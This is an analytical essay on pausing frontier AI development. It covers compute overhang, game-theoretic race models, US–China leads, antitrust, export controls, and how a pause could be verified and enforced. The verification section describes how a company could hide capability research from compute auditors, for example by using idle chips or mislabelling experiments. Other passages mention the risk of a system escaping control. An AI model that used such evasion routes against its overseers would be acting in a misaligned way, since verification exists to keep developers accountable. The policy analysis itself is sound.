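If a company's stock of chips grew as fast as Epoch AI reports chip sales are growing, the company would have 26% more computing power after three months. If its researchers also kept working, and better methods tripled what it could do with each chip every year, the two kinds of growth would multiply. The tripling is only an assumption, used here for illustration.

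| Length of the pause | Growth in chips | Growth in chips and methods together |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Six months | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| One year | 2.5 times | 7.6 times |

If the company normally trained a new model every three months, each would have 1.7 times the resources of the one before. If it skipped a model, the next would have 2.7 times the resources of its predecessor. The new model would resemble the old one less, so testers could rely less on what they had learned from the old one.

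*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues against pausing only training runs, because unused methods would build up and could cause sudden bursts of progress once regulators approved new runs. Developers that had not paused could also steal the methods or learn them as they spread. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position, and prefers to keep development moving at a speed that institutions can handle. Much of that worry is about rivals, but *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

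The danger of overhang is that AI could reach the level it would have reached without a pause in one large step instead of several small ones. Overhang does not by itself put AI ahead of that level. A company that stops for three months has no more chips at the end than it would have had anyway, and it probably has fewer good ideas, because it has learned nothing from the models it didn't train.

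Lifland proposes slowing research on methods as well as training. In the example, only chips would then accumulate, and a three-month pause would lead to a jump of 1.3 times instead of 1.7. The company would still make up some of the lost time. Suppose a milestone is a year away and all capability research stops for the first three months. By Tadepalli's formula, with constant labour and chips growing 2.5-fold a year, the milestone arrives only about two months late, because the company does the postponed work with more chips than it would have had at the time.

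Regulators could also make the restart gradual by limiting the first new training run to the size of the last one before the pause, and allowing a larger run only after testers had studied the result. This would restore some of the small steps that the pause removed, but it would lengthen the delay. It would work badly if companies expected the limits to end soon and saved their best methods until then.

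A sudden jump in training after the pause matters less if the pause comes at the end of development, because the builders already have the system they want to launch and don't need to train a larger one. After a three-month pause they could run about 26% more copies of it, which would make a failure somewhat harder to contain, but they could avoid this by starting with a small number of copies. The overhang would be much more dangerous if they spent the first days after the pause training a successor with everything they had saved up.

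## Why rivals race, and when one of them can afford to stop

A careful developer that pauses may simply let a careless one go first. Suppose the leading developer could launch today with a p of 20%, and three months of safety work would lower that to about 15%, roughly as in Bostrom's model. A rival close behind has a system with a risk of 50%, and whoever launches first settles the matter. If the pause gives the rival a one-in-four chance of launching first, the overall risk is

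0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 50% = 24%,

which is worse than launching at once. In this example, the pause reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of getting there first is below one in seven.

This objection depends on the rival being more dangerous than the leader, as well as fast. If the rival's risk were also 20%, the leader might lose the race by pausing, but the pause could not make a catastrophe more likely. Carlsmith points out that each competitor may race because it expects its own AI to be safer. They cannot all be right, and a developer's belief that it is careful is weak evidence that it is.

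### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is ahead can stop for a while without losing first place, but the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Carlsmith calls this kind of pause "burning a lead". Bostrom finds it relatively attractive because it requires no regulator and is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban.

The size of the lead limits the total delay. A developer three months ahead can stop for three months or work at half speed for six. Either way, it reaches its next milestone three months late, at the same time as its rival. The table applies Bostrom's rates of safety progress to a finished system with a p of 20%, and shows how far p would fall before the lead ran out.

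| Lead over the next developer | p when the lead runs out |
|---|---|
| One month | 18.1% |
| Three months | 14.8% |
| Seven months | 12.8% |
| One year | 11.4% |

With no rivals, the builders in Bostrom's model would wait 1.3 years and launch once p had fallen to 10.5%. A three-month lead is therefore enough for more than half of that reduction. This result depends on the early burst of progress that Bostrom expects. If safety work instead removed a steady 25% of the risk each year, three months would lower p only to 18.6%.

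A sensible leader would keep some of its lead in reserve, because it can't see exactly how far its rivals have got. It could also try to persuade them to pause. Bostrom suggests that if the case for more safety work is clear, a competitor that catches up might agree to stop too, perhaps with some encouragement from its government. The pause could then last until the next developer caught up. If every American company stopped, for example, the pause could last as long as their lead over China.

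A developer without a lead over its rivals can also stop, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It could then put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results. But the developers still racing would continue to create the danger it wanted to avoid.

### How large the leads are

In November 2026 Amodei said the leading American companies were a few months apart and Chinese models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Jack Clark, his co-founder at Anthropic, had given almost the same range for China in October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026).

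Independent estimates vary more. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. However, State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that the performance gap had effectively closed. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because two models can have similar scores even if the weaker one's developer took seven months longer to reach that level.

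Most estimates of the gap between rivals measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Anyone planning a pause needs the forward-looking figure, which is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future chips, staff and methods.

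Release dates make the gap between rivals even harder to measure. Companies launch models every few weeks or months, so a laggard can seem to fall steadily behind and then catch up in a day. Public comparisons also miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it, so a comparison of released models that month would have understated the American lead.

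Leads are short partly because knowledge spreads. In an article on how followers keep up, Epoch AI describes researchers gossiping, changing employers and working out other companies' methods from public information. A breakthrough also shows that something can be done, which may persuade other laboratories to put a lot of effort into doing it too.

Followers also need fewer chips as methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped completely, a developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. By the same arithmetic, the ninefold American advantage in computing power that Parrack reports would give a lead of about 25 months, but Epoch AI measures a gap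 of seven months. The comparison is rough, since no company trains a model on a whole country's chips, but it suggests that Chinese laboratories get considerable help from American work.

### When racing pays

A simple example shows why two developers might race even though both would prefer that both pause. Each values its own victory at 1, its rival's victory at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so an outcome without catastrophe is worth 0.75 to each on average. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both pause and 20% if either races.

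| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 | 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Developer races | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.60, although each would have got 0.71 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in July for the American laboratories' position.

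A more dangerous race can remove both sides' incentive to break a mutual pause. If racing carries a 30% risk, a developer gets 0.71 by keeping to the pause and 0.70 by breaking it. But if one side is already racing, the other still does better by racing (0.53) than by pausing (0.35), so the two could also get stuck in a race.

In what game theorists call a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter will wait for the stag only if he trusts the others to wait too. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation would therefore be easier. The players would still need to trust each other, but they would not need a way to punish cheats.

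How much a developer minds losing is just as important as the danger. If a rival's victory is worth v, a mutual pause is stable when the risk from racing is higher than

1 − 0.95 × (1 + v)/2.

| Value of a rival's victory (v) | Risk above which a mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 53% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

An earlier formal model had a similar result. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. The danger could increase with more teams, more hostility between them and, surprisingly, better information about one another's capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands has some reason to be careful, but one that knows it is slightly behind may cut corners to get ahead.

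In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. When the other country is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too, because your victory is both safer and better for you. When it isn't, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. On the scoring used above, rushing would then give you 0.5 and holding back 0.45 × (1 + v), so holding back is better unless the other country's victory is worth less than about a ninth of your own.

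This reasoning works only if both players believe the danger is real. A developer that thinks racing carries a 5% risk expects 0.95 from breaking the pause and 0.71 from keeping it, so it will race even if the true risk is 50%. Carlsmith accepts that such a player makes the situation worse than in either game, because it may not want a mutual slowdown. Convincing rivals of the danger may therefore do as much good as negotiating with them.

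### When stopping alone pays

If the race is dangerous enough, a developer can do better by stopping even when it knows its rival will carry on. Suppose a rival's victory is worth 0.9, and the risk of catastrophe is 35% with one developer racing and 40% with two. The second racer adds risk because its system might fail in a way the first one's would not. If the rival races, the developer gets

0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585 by stopping, and
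0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 by racing.

If a developer is better off losing the race than continuing it, it is also better off pausing when its rival pauses. Two developers in this position should therefore both stop without any agreement.

The advantage is small, and it depends on how much a rival's victory is worth. If r is the risk when both race, stopping alone pays when it lowers the risk by more than

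(1 − r)(1 − v)/(2v).

With v at 0.9 and r at 40%, one developer's decision to stop would have to lower the risk by 3.3 percentage points. With r at 80%, the required reduction is only 1.1 points, because a developer gives up little by losing a race that will probably end in catastrophe anyway. With v at 0.5 and r at 40%, the required reduction is 30 points, and it is hard to believe that one developer's stopping would achieve that.

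This helps to explain Geoffrey Irving's claim, reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz in August 2026, that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier laboratory. Irving wrote, "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". He acknowledged that this depends on how dangerous the situation is, and said people had recently seen a lot of danger. He would prefer industry-wide coordination, and laws or treaties even more, but thought there might not be time for them.

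Irving also argues that when one laboratory stops, others find it easier to stop. In the stag hunt with a 30% risk, a rival that sees the first developer stop does slightly better by stopping too. The first developer's payoff is 0.71 if the rival follows and 0.35 if it doesn't, compared with 0.53 if both keep racing. Stopping first is better for the developer if the chance that the rival will follow is more than about 50%. A lower chance can be enough if the developer can start again before falling far behind.

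Mowshowitz did not think the danger had reached that point, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. The question is hard to settle with numbers because nobody can measure how much the risk would fall if one company stopped. Irving's argument seems strongest for a company whose rivals already have doubts and could follow quickly, and it is weaker for one whose main rival doesn't believe in the danger.

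### Commercial pressure

Companies have more to lose from a rival's victory than the public does. A safe superintelligence from Google could cure the same diseases as one from OpenAI, so most patients should value the two almost equally, but OpenAI's shareholders would gain much more if OpenAI built it. A pause can therefore be good for nearly everyone but bad for the company that has to decide whether to pause.

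Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his company could have seized "the ChatGPT moment" but chose to release its model a little later, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences".

The pressure to race has grown with the amount of money involved. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash with little regulation, and calls this a recipe for the worst outcomes. He also notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slowdown. In November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the company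 was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

This doesn't prove that Amodei is insincere. If racing is in a company's interest whatever the others do, it can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race until they do. But a shared rule that kept the companies in their current order would also suit the leader. Karpf is right that the companies shouldn't write such rules by themselves. A company that pauses alone gives better evidence of its motives, because it bears the commercial losses.

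Amodei believes that competition can also reward caution. He describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy a responsible practice because it attracts staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. This could work for a short pause if researchers preferred to work for companies that paused. Setting an example works best when the company doing it is ahead, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the better practices don't justify the faster race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate.

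### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

Two companies that want to stop together may break the law by agreeing to do so. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks very much like one. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that the ban protected public safety.

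A company can still pause on its own and say so publicly. Offering to pause if its competitors do is riskier, because regulators might treat the offer as an invitation to collude. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

Samuel Hammond proposes using Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The section lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust claims over what they do under those agreements. The Attorney General first has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used the section in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

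In the plan that Mowshowitz reprints, AI companies would form a consortium with narrow exemptions for sharing safety and security practices. They would pay for an independent body to test models, monitor internal deployment and collect incident reports. The consortium would also enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. Hammond would address China later, because he thinks the American companies have to solve their own problem first.

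The great advantage of this plan is that it could start quickly, because the law already exists. But participation is voluntary, and in the prisoner's dilemma above, a company allowed to join a pause would still do better by staying out. In a stag hunt, the plan could lead to a successful pause, because companies that want to cooperate could talk openly and check on one another. To stop a company determined to race, the government would need a law that applied to everyone. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws and argues that solving coordination problems between private companies is an ordinary job of government.

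The exemption also needs limits. Companies allowed to discuss delays could use the same meetings to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. An exemption that expired after a few months and covered only the agreed safety work would leave less room for this.

### The fear of a Chinese victory

An American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory, so the same problem arises between countries. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. It focuses on the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to obey them. A government that controlled a superintelligence might need far fewer, and its citizens might never get another chance to remove it.

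This fear makes pausing much less attractive. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction should set v at 0, and would then break a mutual pause unless racing carried a risk of more than 53%. Carlsmith thinks advocates of AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. He doubts that anyone can safely ignore the danger of permanent authoritarianism.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likewise accuses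 Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as beyond question.

Bauschard's last point applies to China too, because the Communist Party would gain nothing from a misaligned superintelligence that escaped its control. The argument for racing is therefore strongest if alignment is fairly easy, but a pause is also less necessary in that case. If alignment is hard, a hurried American victory may be no better than a Chinese one.

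### How an American pause would affect China

The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models and algorithms to steal. They would also have weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones.

Anthropic has given this argument some support, perhaps unintentionally. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports the company's claim that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation. If so, part of their speed depends on American progress. If Chinese laboratories were seven months behind and worked at half speed without new American models to learn from, they would need 14 months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped.

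Nobody knows whether half is the right figure. Chinese researchers could keep learning from existing American models for some time, and they have ideas of their own. The effect depends on which work stops. If American companies hold back releases but keep training, they cut off distillation but create better models for spies to steal. If they stop training but keep releasing finished models, distillation can continue.

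Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's plan as a "fast follow" strategy, which includes working hard to catch up in chip production. According to the essay, China is likely to do best at applying AI, since it already leads in most forms of advanced manufacturing. A short American pause at the frontier would do little to change the contest over applications, because factories on both sides could keep using their existing models.

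China may also come to have its own reasons to slow down. Clark thinks Chinese models are still too weak to produce runaway swarms of agents, but expects them to bring the same risks within months. A Chinese company that had just suffered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might take an American proposal more seriously.

### Export controls and the November rule

The United States can lengthen its lead both by working faster and by limiting China's access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools for making them are the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic thinks the democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but only a small lead in model quality. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten export controls further.

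Chinese companies had been getting round the existing controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Laboratories that relied on those data centres may have to develop their next models with fewer chips.

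If the rule slowed every Chinese laboratory by half, American companies could also work at half speed without losing any of their lead, which would make a longer pause much easier. The rule is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether it will slow them that much. Officials may grant licences, smugglers may supply some chips, and Chinese companies may build better chips or learn to manage with fewer.

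A longer lead could also frighten China. If AI speeds up its own development, a country that stays seven months behind could face a growing gap in capability. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that governments might take extreme preventive action, or develop AI more recklessly to keep up, if they expected the United States to gain the power to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that such overwhelming power is possible, but a government could act on the fear of it.

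They therefore examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is not enough, because the gains from breaking it might be enormous and a later president might have different intentions. But they think reassurance is more feasible if rivals are unsure what American AI can do or what the government would do with it. One measure they consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how models should behave. A visible pause might also help, because pausing would set back a country that wanted to dominate the others. The pause would be more convincing if the United States did not further restrict China's supply of chips at the same time, so the two policies partly conflict.

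### How long the United States could wait

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the China objection by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since they have very different lengths of pause in mind.

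A three-month pause would fit within the smallest American lead over China that Epoch AI has measured, four months, provided that all the American companies stopped together and their secrets did not leak. With the average lead of seven months, they would have four months to spare. The 1.3-year pause in Bostrom's model would outlast the lead unless Chinese progress slowed considerably. A pause of several years would almost certainly require China to stop as well.

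An American company acting alone has less time to pause than American companies acting together. With rivals a few months behind, it could stop for some weeks and keep a reasonable lead. An antitrust exemption or a law that brought the other American companies into the pause could therefore more than double the time available, without negotiations with China.

If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, neither country would have a lead that allowed it to pause alone. Bostrom suggests that both might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI centres were idle. The two governments have some contacts to build on. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid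 growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking that both sides comply.

Carlsmith warns that pessimism about these talks could prove self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, a country that assumes its rival will race has good reason to race too, and the rival can then cite this as proof that cooperation was never possible. The United States can test China's willingness to cooperate at little risk by making the offer while it is still ahead and preparing to resume work if China refuses.

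## How a pause is enforced, and how it ends

A country that agrees to pause will want to know that its rivals have stopped too, but their word is weak evidence. A company can announce that it has postponed a training run it never meant to start, and a government can close its civilian laboratories while a military one keeps working. A pause is more credible if outsiders can inspect it and would probably catch cheaters before they benefited.

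Suppose a secret training run takes four months and inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering it each month. The run then has a 24% chance of finishing unnoticed. That rises to 66% if the monthly chance of discovery is only 10%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating even if they would probably miss it in any one month, provided that cheating takes long enough.

### Checking that others have stopped

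Verification starts with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised ones and only a few companies make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how verification could work and comes with a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

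Under the draft, governments would start locating chips by asking owners to declare their data centres. The United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some, so intelligence agencies would compare the declarations with sales records and electricity use, listen to whistleblowers and make surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

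To finish a training run of 10^26 operations in three months, a developer breaking the pause would need roughly 13,000 H100 chips, drawing nearly 20 megawatts. This assumes each chip runs at half its top speed, or about 10^15 operations a second. A site that size would be hard to hide from inspectors in an empty desert but fairly easy among ordinary data centres.

Once inspectors know where the large sites are, the simplest check is whether the chips are switched on. Idle chips draw little power, so inspectors can check this by measuring power use, without looking at the software. This reveals few trade secrets, but it misses every site that nobody has declared or found. Switching off all the chips would also stop the builders from studying their system. If some chips keep running, inspectors have to find out what they are being used for.

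Audited accounts are one way to do that. In Larsen and Dean's proposed scheme, a company logs every job on its chips, recording who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training. Staff then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers decide which jobs improve capabilities. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

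The auditor could still miss chips that the company left out of the log, or jobs that it put in the wrong category. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the company's computing power is idle because of spares, breakdowns and new racks. If the company had a 15% cap on capability research and secretly used the idle chips for it as well, that research would get almost 50% more computing power. By Tadepalli's formula, this would speed up the company's software progress by about 19%, with labour held constant. Auditors could catch this by comparing the accounts with the electricity bill, but capability experiments passed off as safety research would be harder to spot.

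Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first. The inspectors would begin by checking whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later do some of this work, but the technology is at an early stage.

All these checks are weakest against research on algorithms. A researcher can find a better training method with a small cluster, and satellites can't detect that work. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, in two and a half years one chip could do what 16 do now. Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and leave those below 10^22 unmonitored, but after a little over four years a run at the lower limit could produce a model as capable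 as one trained at the upper limit today.

They would therefore restrict the research too, although they call this "normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods, so finding a new method in one would be evidence of forbidden research. This might catch a company that used its new method during the pause, but not one that waited until the pause ended.

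A short pause could manage without most of these restrictions. If efficiency improves by a factor of three a year, it improves by a factor of about 1.3 in three months, so the smallest cluster worth finding would shrink by only a quarter. The danger is a sudden jump in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

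A pause at the end of development is also harder to verify because the system already exists. Its builders could break the pause by connecting it to the internet or having it work on a successor, and either would take only a small part of the chips they were allowed for safety tests. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, partly because controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them. In a late pause, inspectors would have to be inside the building to monitor who could access the weights and what each copy of the system was doing. Embedded evaluators could do this for their own government, but a rival government would want to send its own inspectors.

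Much of this would have to be ready beforehand. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread and algorithms improve, or if somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. They may not know when they have passed the point of no return. Starting a register of chips now would be cheap compared with searching for them in an emergency.

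### Companies, national laws and treaties

A single company can pause tomorrow. A law takes months or years to pass but applies to everyone in the country, and a treaty takes longer still.

| | Company action | National law | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | One company, and any that follow it | Every developer in the country | Every country that joins |
| Likely length | Weeks or a few months, until a rival catches up | Months, or as long as the country's lead lasts | Whatever the members agree, possibly decades |
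| Main dangers | A careless rival launches first, and nobody checks the company's work | Work moves abroad or to the military, and officials gain too much power | Members cheat in secret, or the ban never ends |

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic promised to spend some months working out with governments and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice. Sceptics saw a business strategy. Audited accounts would help a company answer them by letting others see where its chips went. Larsen and Dean hope that companies will adopt the accounts voluntarily, and that any later law will be quicker to write because the process will already have been tried.

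The White House has moved faster than Congress. Amodei writes that its Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that the administration in effect already approves advanced models before release. But a president can easily abandon an informal arrangement.

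Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer.
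- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

SAFE AI comes closest to authorising a pause. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into frontier models. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). As Hashim and colleagues describe it, MONITOR would require a licence to release a model, so a company might still be able to use an unlicensed one for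 its own research.

The emergency power in SAFE AI would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Amodei fears a serious loss of control within 6 to 12 months, so the emergency power might be the only part of the bill in force if that happened. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

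Amodei's five principles outline a further bill. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train or internally deploy a frontier model, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The principles also include embedded evaluators, the waiting period and a way to pace frontier development. The government could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that prevented arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still prefers it to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

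Anthropic's lobbying had looked weaker than this a month earlier, in October, when a draft bill it had been circulating in Congress leaked. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. A superintelligence that might kill everyone would exceed either threshold, so it matters more whether the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous or the company would have to prove that it is safe. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion market, which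 is a good reason for Congress to write the rule on burden of proof itself.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would reach furthest. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and check each other's compliance independently. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries alone might last a couple of years before another country caught up. Members would therefore control chip exports to countries outside the treaty, and could escalate from diplomacy to sanctions to stronger measures against anyone who tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, and offer a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building.

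The AI Futures Project has its own international proposal, called Plan A, and treats MIRI's treaty as an alternative, which it calls Plan S. Either could be the deal that Lifland hopes to negotiate after an American pause. If China refuses, his fallback is Plan B, which includes efforts to slow China down. Plan A is still a think tank proposal, and the US and Chinese governments have not agreed to any slowdown.

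### How enforcement can do harm

Bostrom warns that exempting national security from a pause would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where there would be more interest in destructive uses and less public oversight. Alignment work might be less competent there, and a small group could find it easier to seize power. An international agreement could avoid this if it covered military projects and let inspectors enter them, though armed forces are usually especially reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. A national law could avoid it more simply by applying the same pause to the government's own laboratories.

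In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht expects that if only the United States paused, chips, money and talent would move abroad, beyond the reach of democratic governments. A treaty would have to include every capable country, because any that stayed out could become a haven for AI companies. He also doubts that Congress would wait for a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres, backed by controls on chip exports, and moderate Democrats rejected it within hours. A coalition broad enough to pass something similar would have many aims besides preventing catastrophe, such as protecting jobs. Leicht expects it to settle for a popular domestic halt and leave the difficult parts for later.

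One reply, *contra leicht on ai pauses*, objects that Leicht treats the chance of human extinction as negligible and assumes that public opinion will hardly change. The second objection has since grown stronger. By November, Leicht himself thought that Congress and the president might be willing to restrain AI very soon, with or without a deal with China. If nobody had designed a better method by then, he expected them to use blunt measures such as shutting down a laboratory or two or banning new models.

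Relocation abroad is a more serious concern for a halt of several years than for one of three months. Moving thousands of chips and building a place to put them take time, and most staff would stay if they expected to return to work after three months. Companies that already rent computing power abroad could move faster, so a national pause should cover a company's work abroad as well as at home.

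Enforcing a pause also gives the enforcers a great deal of power. Bostrom thinks a strong enforcement apparatus could make the future more totalitarian, and that a tightly enforced global ban carries some risk of global tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. They would limit the danger of abuse with multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

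This answer is persuasive for a treaty that prevents anyone from building a superintelligence, but less so for a late pause. The system is finished by then, and whoever guards it could be tempted to use it. An official with the power to stop everyone else would be especially well placed to do so. So no one person or agency should be able to run the system alone, and the people who can halt a company should not also control its weights.

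According to Bostrom, a poorly designed law might slow down useful products and keep safety staff busy with forms while doing nothing about the real dangers. This risk is greatest when the rules are complex. The main rule of a short pause can be simple, since an inspector can check whether a system is connected to the internet more easily than whether a company has a good safety culture. Exemptions for safety research would still require some paperwork.

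### Why a pause might last too long or end too soon

Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that people could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares the second case to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to wait another minute. People often give far more weight to an immediate danger than to a distant one, so each time the launch date arrived, they might want to wait a little longer.

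A pause could be extended again and again even if everyone involved was rational. The people who decide on a launch will seldom be very old or very sick, so they may have personal reasons to prefer a wait of decades. By then, younger people with the same preference may have replaced them. Officials also have more to fear from approving a disaster than from delaying a cure, because patients who die during a delay rarely know whom to blame.

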